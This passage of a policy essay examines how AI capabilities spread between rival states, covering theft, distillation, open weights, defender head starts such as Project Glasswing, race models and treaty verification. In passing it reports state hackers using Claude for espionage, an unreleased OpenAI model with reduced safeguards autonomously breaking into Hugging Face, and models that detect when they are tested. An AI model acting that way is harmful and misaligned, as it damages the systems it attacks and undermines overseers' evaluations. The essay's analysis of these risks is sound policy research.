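A state can also use a foreign model without copying it. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the operation, and people intervened only for a handful of decisions. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, working in the same way.

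A Russian group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service, used Claude at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. It also took a complete software kit for a vision system from a drone supplier, so a hosted model helped one state to steal a different military technology from another.

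State institutions also use hosted models for ordinary research. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

A developer can shut off a hosted model and see what its users do with it, which is a serious drawback for a foreign government. When Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their customers' requests to Claude, its American developer received surveillance footage from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese army, and live credentials for a Russian government database. Neither customer had chosen to use an American model. A careful intelligence service may well prefer to run a somewhat weaker open-weight model on its own machines.

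Identity checks and bans can restrict this route. Publishing less research has no effect on it, because the state is using a product that the company sells.

### Finding it independently

A rival that gets nothing from the leader may still reach the same result. The search is easier if the rival knows that a solution exists, as Soviet physicists did after Hiroshima. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and showed that this greatly improved its results on hard problems. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published a paper on how it was trained.

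Whether R1 counts as independent discovery is disputed. The US agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1 and another model, V3, between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list of those American models is unreliable, however, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after R1. DeepSeek may have used earlier American models, and part of the list may relate to later versions of DeepSeek's own models, but the agencies' advisory does not establish how much R1 depended on American models.

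Even if DeepSeek had help, the episode shows how much a product launch reveals to competitors. OpenAI withheld the method, but by selling the model it showed every competitor that long reasoning was worth the effort. To hide that too, a company would have to keep the model to itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do with their strongest models. The company then loses the revenue from selling it, and the secret lasts only until a competitor makes the same discovery and announces it.

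### What leaked methods are worth

The value of newer methods can be measured by the compute they save. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, methods that are m months newer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6^(m/12), which is about 2.4 for six months. A training run that would have cost $300 million in compute would then cost about $122 million with methods six months newer.

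Stealing a rival's methods gives a significant but limited benefit to a country with far less compute. A country with a sixteenth of its rival's compute would need methods almost 19 months newer than the rival's to make up the difference. Theft can only bring its methods up to the rival's level, so it would still be behind because it has fewer chips.

Methods may be worth even more than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many in roughly three months if each ran at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Many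 governments could afford such a cluster but don't know how to use it so well.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because finding a good method takes many experiments and most of them fail. The final training run may be fairly cheap even when the research behind it was expensive. A rival that obtains the method skips the experiments. This helps companies with little compute the most because, as Epoch AI observes, they find it harder to run their own.

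The sixfold figure is an average, and a particular leak could be worth much more or less. The figure probably includes gains from better training data, which a rival would not get from a description of a method. Some methods may also help mainly on very large runs that a rival cannot afford. A single leak moves the rival forward only once, so it would need a steady supply of new methods to keep pace with the leader. A well-placed employee provides such a supply, as open publication did for everyone for a decade.

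### Adding the routes together

A rival needs only one route to succeed, so the effect of closing a route depends on how fast the others are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate this. Suppose the routes are independent and each has a constant rate, which is the average number of times per year it would deliver the capability. The expected time until the rival gets the capability is then one divided by the sum of the rates.

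Take three routes with invented rates of 0.6 a year for publication, 0.3 for staff and 0.1 for theft:

| Case | Publication | Staff | Theft | Total | Expected delay | Chance that the rival succeeds within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes open | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 year | 63% |
| Publication ends | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| Publication ends and the rival steals more | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 years | 55% |

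Ending publication adds 18 months to the delay if the rival doesn't respond, but only three months if the rival steals more. If theft rose to 0.7, the delay would return to one year, and the state would have given up the benefits of open research without gaining any time.

Secrecy is also less valuable when a capability can spread quickly by another route. If the first case also includes distillation at a rate of 1.0, the expected delay with everything open is six months. Ending publication then extends it to about eight and a half months, a gain of two and a half months instead of 18. A government in that position would do better to stop distillation first, since that alone would extend the delay to a year.

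In practice, the routes are not independent. Ding was planning a company in China while he copied Google's files, so his case counts as both staff movement and theft. One intrusion could expose methods and weights on the same day, and a published paper makes independent discovery easier everywhere. Commey's model rules out such common shocks. The rate for each route also changes as a rival learns or a company improves its security.

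The addition also assumes that each route alone delivers everything the rival needs. If the rival needs both a stolen method and a shipment of chips, it has to wait for whichever comes later. A state that can delay the chips for three years gains little from guarding a method that will leak in two, unless the method would let the rival use the chips it already has.

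## Whom withholding delays

A developer that withholds a model to slow a rival state also withholds it from hospitals, software maintainers and allied governments that could use it to protect themselves. The rival may have spies, skilled engineers and other suppliers. A hospital has none of these, so it may wait longer. Withholding therefore protects people only if it delays attackers more than defenders.

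### Fixes that spread, and harms without a fix

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what makes a published result more useful to attackers or to defenders. Publication gives attackers little if they would have found the result themselves or heard it from each other, or if they can't turn it into a working attack. Defenders also have to be able to understand the result, and then they need a fix. Publication helps them most when it draws more people into looking for a fix, and when a good fix exists and can reach everyone at risk.

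Software flaws often meet these conditions. Attackers find many flaws on their own, and a company can write a patch once and send it to millions of machines. By convention, researchers tell the maker privately and publish the details after about 90 days. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that AI researchers had borrowed the view from computer security that disclosure usually favours defence, without checking whether AI meets the same conditions.

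Published discoveries are harder to defend against in other fields. In 2003 the American computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to turn the key to one door into a master key for the whole building. No patch could fix the locks, so owners who wanted to be safe had to replace them. A recipe for a dangerous pathogen is worse, because a vaccine can take years to develop and people must then manufacture it and agree to take it. There is no fix for a nuclear explosion. AI can also do harm by fooling people, for instance with convincing fake news, and people's habits change much more slowly than software.

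A general-purpose model can fall into several of these categories. The same model might find a software flaw that a company patches within a week and also give advice about a pathogen with no vaccine. If the developer hosts the model, it can try to block the advice about pathogens and still let users look for software flaws. If it publishes the weights, users can remove the blocks, so the decision to publish should depend mainly on the uses that have no fix.

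### Who would get the capability anyway

Commey quantifies two of these conditions, access by other routes and the speed of defence. For each group, λ is the yearly rate at which it obtains an adequate substitute for the withheld model, combined across all routes.

After t years, the group's chance of having a substitute is 1 − e^(−λt). If the developer publishes the weights, that chance rises to 1 immediately. Release therefore adds e^(−λt), or q × e^(−λt) if q measures how useful the capability is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders. With q equal to 1 for everyone, the results after one year are:

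| Group | Rate per year | Average wait if the model is withheld | Chance of a substitute after one year | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | About 0 | Indefinite | About 0 | Almost 1 |

Releasing a model helps sophisticated adversaries less than it helps defenders, because more of the adversaries would already have a substitute. It helps opportunists most, such as small-time criminals who would download a model but would not steal or distil one.

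The ranking of the first two groups is easily reversed. In Commey's own baseline, the capability is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which narrows the gap, with release adding 0.43 to the adversaries and 0.47 to the defenders. At these rates, adversaries gain more from release once the capability is about 28 percent more useful to them than to defenders. The ranking also reverses if defenders have the better routes. With a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and only 0.22 to the defenders.

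Suppose a rival state close to the frontier needs six months on average to get a capability on its own, roughly China's lag, which is a rate of 2 a year. Release then adds 0.61 to the probability that the rival has the capability after three months, but only 0.14 after a year. Withholding the model therefore makes a large difference for a few months and very little afterwards. But six months is a guess, since a lag on benchmarks is not the time that a particular army or agency needs to get a model it can use.

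#### Why the gains do not settle the matter

A government also has to consider what each group does with the capability. Suppose, to invent an example, that one unit of it prevents 10 units of harm if defenders have it, causes 8 if sophisticated adversaries have it, and causes 3 if opportunists have it. Release then prevents 5.0 units of harm (0.50 × 10) and causes 6.1 (0.39 × 8 + 1 × 3). Withholding is better here, even though defenders gain more of the capability from release than sophisticated adversaries do.

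If opportunists caused only 1 unit of harm, the total would fall to 4.1 and release would be better. But nobody can recall published weights, so Commey adds a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. A penalty of 1 unit would raise the total to 5.1 and make withholding better again.

If the rival state already has an equally good model, withholding this one does not reduce what the rival can do. The government then has to weigh the protection defenders lose when the model is withheld against the risk that others will misuse it if it is released, and the fact that release cannot be undone. It may still have good reasons to keep the model closed, but they concern criminals and terrorists more than the rival.

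In the full calculation, Commey compares four policies and assumes that large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. A developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. With the baseline inputs, the head start is best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, release with safeguards is best in 43.6 percent, the head start in 31.3 percent, continued control in 18.3 percent and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent.

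These percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose for the inputs, and they are not the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, continued control rises to 32.3 percent, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4 percent.

All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how long a state agency or a small hospital takes to get a substitute, or how many attackers act only because an AI model is free to download. The calculation also treats access as all or nothing, although a real substitute might be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

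The baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which is more than a small hospital can buy but not more than a state can. When Commey adds such delays, immediate release with safeguards beats the head start only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the argument for release, because the defenders who most need help are usually the slowest to install anything.

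### A head start for defenders

In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. That August, before OpenAI had published the largest version, two computer scientists from Brown University released a version they had trained themselves. The delay gave researchers time to study misuse, but defenders had no patch to install in the meantime.

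A head start is more promising when defenders have something to fix. It works only if they deploy their protection before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year, adversaries acquire substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take a little under five months on average. A one-year head start then succeeds about 70 percent of the time, and a three-month head start succeeds 42 percent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

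#### Claude Mythos

The largest trial of withholding so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme started with about 50 organisations and in June added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).

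Companies that could fix their own code made quick progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was much slower to benefit. By the same date, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. The company had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 percent. Even after a flaw is patched, machines remain vulnerable until their owners install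 the update.

The security company VulnCheck has been the programme's most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger instead of the dashboard's total. It also treats more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. That reading looks mistaken, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

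VulnCheck's strongest evidence for hype is that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. But that number could be low either because the flaws were never dangerous or because defenders used their head start to fix them before attackers could exploit them.

The complaint about maintainers' workload is better founded. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Finding flaws has become easy, but checking and fixing them still takes skilled people's time, so earlier access to a model does not by itself make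 μ much larger.

#### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI had a model comparable to Mythos Preview within a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran both models through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which no model had completed before Mythos. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two.

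That did not end the head start, because OpenAI is also an American company that can restrict what its users do. In May it launched its own defensive programme, Daybreak. Openly released weights threaten the head start more directly. By July Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step attack once in ten attempts, though it remained well behind the best closed models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. At their pace so far, open-source maintainers are unlikely to clear their backlog in that time.

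Anthropic has since widened access without handing over the full model. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches, but cannot give it other instructions. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Supplying results instead of the model should favour defenders, provided that the company checks who owns the code, because an attacker could exploit a list of unpatched flaws in somebody else's program.

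The developer also chooses who counts as a defender, and its interests may differ from the public's. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* mentions suspicions that Anthropic's caution was partly marketing. Commey argues more generally that a company earns money from controlled access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Developers can also publish too readily, for example to undercut a competitor, if the harm from misuse falls on other people.

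### The security case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can examine a model more thoroughly when they have their own copy. They can test it without the developer's permission and adapt it to local needs. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce the model or see its training data. And if outsiders discover a dangerous ability after release, the developer can correct the next version but not the copies people already have.

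A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the argument about wider defence. An autonomous AI agent got into parts of the company's systems, and the security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Commercial hosted models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

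The case does not show that every model should be public. OpenAI's investigation found that the break-in was mainly carried out by one of its own unreleased models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so neither open weights nor ordinary hosted access caused it. A provider could also set up an emergency service for vetted security teams, or give them a private copy of its model. In July, however, the defenders used an open-weight model.

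Open weights also reach defenders no company would think to select, such as maintainers of obscure software or hospitals in poor countries. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that organisations with old systems and little money face stronger attackers but often cannot put AI defences to use, so a free model may not help them much. They may gain more when a well-equipped defender repairs widely used software. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it.

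Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. DeepSeek's price allows poor defenders to test their networks, but also allows poor attackers to try many networks.

#### Independence from suppliers

For governments outside the United States and China, the strongest argument for open weights may be that nobody else can switch off a model they run themselves. The risk of losing access became concrete in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to disable two models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this risk with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Open weights are a much cheaper safeguard, but they cover only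 the versions already published, so a country that relies on Chinese models would still depend on China for the next one.

R Street Institute's *Open-Source AI in America* argues that the United States should treat open models as a national security priority, because otherwise the rest of the world will build on Chinese technology and standards. But a release that wins influence abroad also gives China the weights. China would learn little from an American open-weight model no better than Kimi K3, whereas publishing the weights of a frontier model would give away a lead of several months.

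#### What cannot be undone

The main reply to all these arguments is that developers cannot take back a released model, even if users later weaken or remove its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further. They also caution that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because each new generation of models can do more.

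Removable safeguards still have some value because many casual users won't bother to remove them, although a state agency will. In Commey's model, this counts as a benefit. The size of the benefit is unknown, and it may shrink as people share versions with the safeguards already removed.

Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights only after a rigorous assessment shows that the risks are manageable, with stricter conditions for more capable models. That would allow most open releases to continue and hold back the few that could do lasting damage. But no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Unless developers in the United States and China accept similar limits, the cautious ones can delay a capability's spread only until someone else publishes a model that has it.

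## Races and agreements between states

A developer with a long lead can use part of it for safety, by testing a system for longer or limiting what it can do, and still finish ahead. Bostrom argued that openness about science and code removes this option. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them reach the frontier and the leader's margin shrinks.

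Bostrom imagines a safety control that takes six months to build and test, and that developers can install only after the rest of the system works. A leader with a one-year lead can add the control and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead must either skip it or let a less careful competitor overtake. A safety measure that weakens the system, say by making it run a hundred times slower, creates the same problem. With more competitors, a joint slowdown is harder to arrange, and it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

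With China four to eight months behind, American developers would have just about enough time for one such delay. Publication only partly explains why the lag is so short, since rivals also hire developers' staff, steal their work and distil their models.

### What openness offers in return

Openness also spreads power. If only one company or government had the key methods, it could keep most of the benefits of advanced AI, a danger Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepted that openness makes such a monopoly less likely. But when everyone has the methods, the advantage goes to those with the most compute, who tend to be already rich and powerful. Today that would favour the United States.

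Bostrom thought sharing safety methods was good for everyone, as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety work because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, which they can test. Openness about goals can also ease a race, since a competitor that expects to share in the leader's success has less reason to cut corners on safety. Openness about capabilities gives governments time to prepare, but it may also spur rivals on.

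A developer could try to gain from both openness and secrecy by publishing its early research and keeping later work secret, as the leading AI companies have done. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits later.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is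 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, and each knows the other's capability. The weaker team drops all precautions and scores 0.9. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.3, which lowers its score to 0.9, before it would lose. It chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If open publication halved the lead to 0.15, the risk would rise to 85 percent. If enmity fell to 0.3, the original lead would be enough for full safety.

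Now suppose each team knows only its own capability and µ is 2. The same leader's best choice is a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40 percent. If it learned that its rival's capability was 0.9, it would cut safety to 0.3, but if the rival's capability was 0.1, it could take full precautions.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, with two teams and an enmity of 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

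| Range of capabilities (µ) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing more about a rival's progress can raise the danger. When teams know only their own capability, a weak team takes big risks, but it wins only if the other team is also weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever its rival is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak. The result depends on enmity, and with an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is lower when capabilities are public (42 percent) than when they are private (56 percent).

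The number of teams also affects the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, the risk is between 60 and 67 percent whatever the teams know. Shared science can therefore increase the risk both by shrinking the lead and by bringing in more competitors.

### Secrecy and worst-case guesses

Teams in the model know the odds even when they cannot see each other's progress, but real governments have to guess. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on how dangerous that is. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, considers ambiguity the main threat. In her view, a state that cannot tell what its rival has built will assume the worst, build up its own forces and perhaps strike early. AI progress is harder to observe than missile silos, which can be counted by satellite, because it is hidden in code,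 data and private computing clusters. She wants developers to reveal enough for others to follow their progress, such as test results and the scale of training, while keeping their designs secret. She concedes that a state that does this alone may lose out.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries more about speed. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

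The missile race of the 1950s supports Kreps's argument. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of factories "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four missiles, it had 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

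Emery-Xu and colleagues also revised the race model so that the team with the higher score no longer always wins. Its probability of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where d is its advantage in score and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A team with an advantage of 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time when m is 1 and 95 percent when m is 10.

In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting corners gains a team little, and a team that can see it is far behind has little reason to try. When m is high, small leads decide the race, and two teams that can see they are close will both drop precautions.

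Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a field and to rise as researchers learn what works. It could become very high if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, because a small lead would then grow. Disclosing capabilities may therefore calm a race at first and make it worse near the end.

Their historical cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. They classify the missile race as one of private information and the space race as one of public information, because the Sputnik launch in October 1957 showed everyone what the Soviet Union could do. But the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the Soviet intercontinental missile, so the launch was evidence of Soviet capability in both races.

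The revised model also covers disasters that the losing team causes while testing. Both teams then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The revised model fits AI better than a race with a single finishing line, because AI systems can cause harm during testing, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did.

### How much a leader can afford to slow down

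In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in September for slower progress, citing that break-in and warning that AI was increasingly building its own successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, having companies in democracies agree on limits, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

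In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, Amodei argues that democracies acting alone can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if they slowed any further. The present lead is shorter than the year or two he wants.

He would therefore widen it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. Anthropic had made a similar case in May in *2028* (2026), whose favourable scenario, according to The Decoder, gives the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

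Qian doubts that any lead will ever feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that more was always better. China consistently trails on benchmarks, so people point to its other strengths. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into comparable computing power. People also worry that Chinese researchers are returning home, although of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If each of these fears counts as a reason not to slow down, the need to get ahead first can always be used to argue against regulation.

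In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead is large enough for full safety when it equals the enmity. Nobody can measure either quantity in practice, and policies that increase the lead may also increase the enmity. If export controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but the enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.50 to 0.44, even though the leader would be further ahead.

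A wider gap may also make the lagging state more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a technology before they know how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of its results, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times*, which has already called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

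Amodei's limit also depends on China keeping its present speed if American companies slowed down. *America First*, an openly speculative blog post, suggests that China might slow down too, because followers partly copy the leader. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed. If China carries on as before, it catches up in a year. If half of China's progress comes from copying, and that half slows in proportion, catching up takes two years. The share that comes from copying is unknown, but the more China relies on distillation, the more time American companies could take.

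The harm from losing the lead is just as uncertain. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic for assuming that new AI abilities reach armed forces almost immediately. If this takes years, having models that are a few months behind matters less.

The American government has refused to slow down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins".

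### What an agreement would have to limit

If both countries slowed down together, the one ahead would not have to use up its lead. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

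States cannot easily share civilian AI while withholding military AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military forms are often functionally identical. Inspectors checking either form would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies set standards that make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware.

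Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. China's DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been over the limit. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

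Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that better methods would steadily undermine the limits on compute. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, this would take about two and a half years. A single discovery can also reduce the requirement suddenly, as the transformer may have done by a factor of seven.

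### What inspectors could see

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with limits on research. He leaves open which research a treaty should ban. How much inspectors could learn depends heavily on who does the work:

| Where the research happens | What outsiders can see | What they cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and open laboratories | Papers, shared code, talks and authors' names | Unpublished experiments |
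| Companies | Products, job advertisements, and staff who leave and talk | Internal models, code and methods, unless inspectors are let in |
| Secret state programmes | Perhaps power use, chip purchases or the disappearance of known researchers | The staff, data centres and results, and possibly that the programme exists |

At companies that declare themselves, AI tools could read all the code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Auditors could work on site, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have a similar role, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them.

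Inspectors could also examine the training code on large monitored clusters. A method unknown before the ban would be evidence of forbidden research. A model that performed better than its permitted compute and methods could explain would be weaker evidence. Developers still cannot predict a model's abilities well, and some models can now detect when they are being tested, so a surprising score would only be a reason to investigate.

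Published work is the easiest to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. But he also proposes that researchers submit results for review before publication, which would remove some of that evidence. Flerov was alerted by the absence of fission papers, but if a treaty stopped papers on banned topics everywhere, their absence would reveal nothing.

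#### Finding a secret programme

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Under the 2025 draft treaty, a cluster of that size could legally operate outside monitored facilities. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. If it borrowed a monitored cluster for the final training run, inspectors could catch it there, but a state with a large hidden data centre could avoid that check.

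Researchers may be easier to find than chips. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of them can advance the frontier, and he counts whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work among the best ways to detect secret projects. Governments could pay informants and offer their families asylum. The United States has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 under a scheme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties.

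Whistleblowing is most likely to expose large projects. In a hypothetical case where each member of staff independently had a 0.5 percent chance of speaking out in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 92 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people about 10 percent. In practice, a secret programme would choose people who were unlikely to talk. As AI systems take over more of the research, a project will need fewer people, and Scher warns that eventually it may need only compute.

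An AI treaty could let inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections, and states may not refuse them, but no country has ever requested one. Inspectors also have to know where to look. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke an international ban, operated in closed cities that most maps left out. Apart from chips, an AI programme needs no distinctive materials that could help inspectors find it.

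### The cost to scientific freedom

Scher's measures would make some AI research a crime and put many researchers under surveillance. Inspectors might interview them, search their homes and computers, and monitor their work devices. He also considers polygraphs and sting operations, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to roughly 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, but admits this is speculative.

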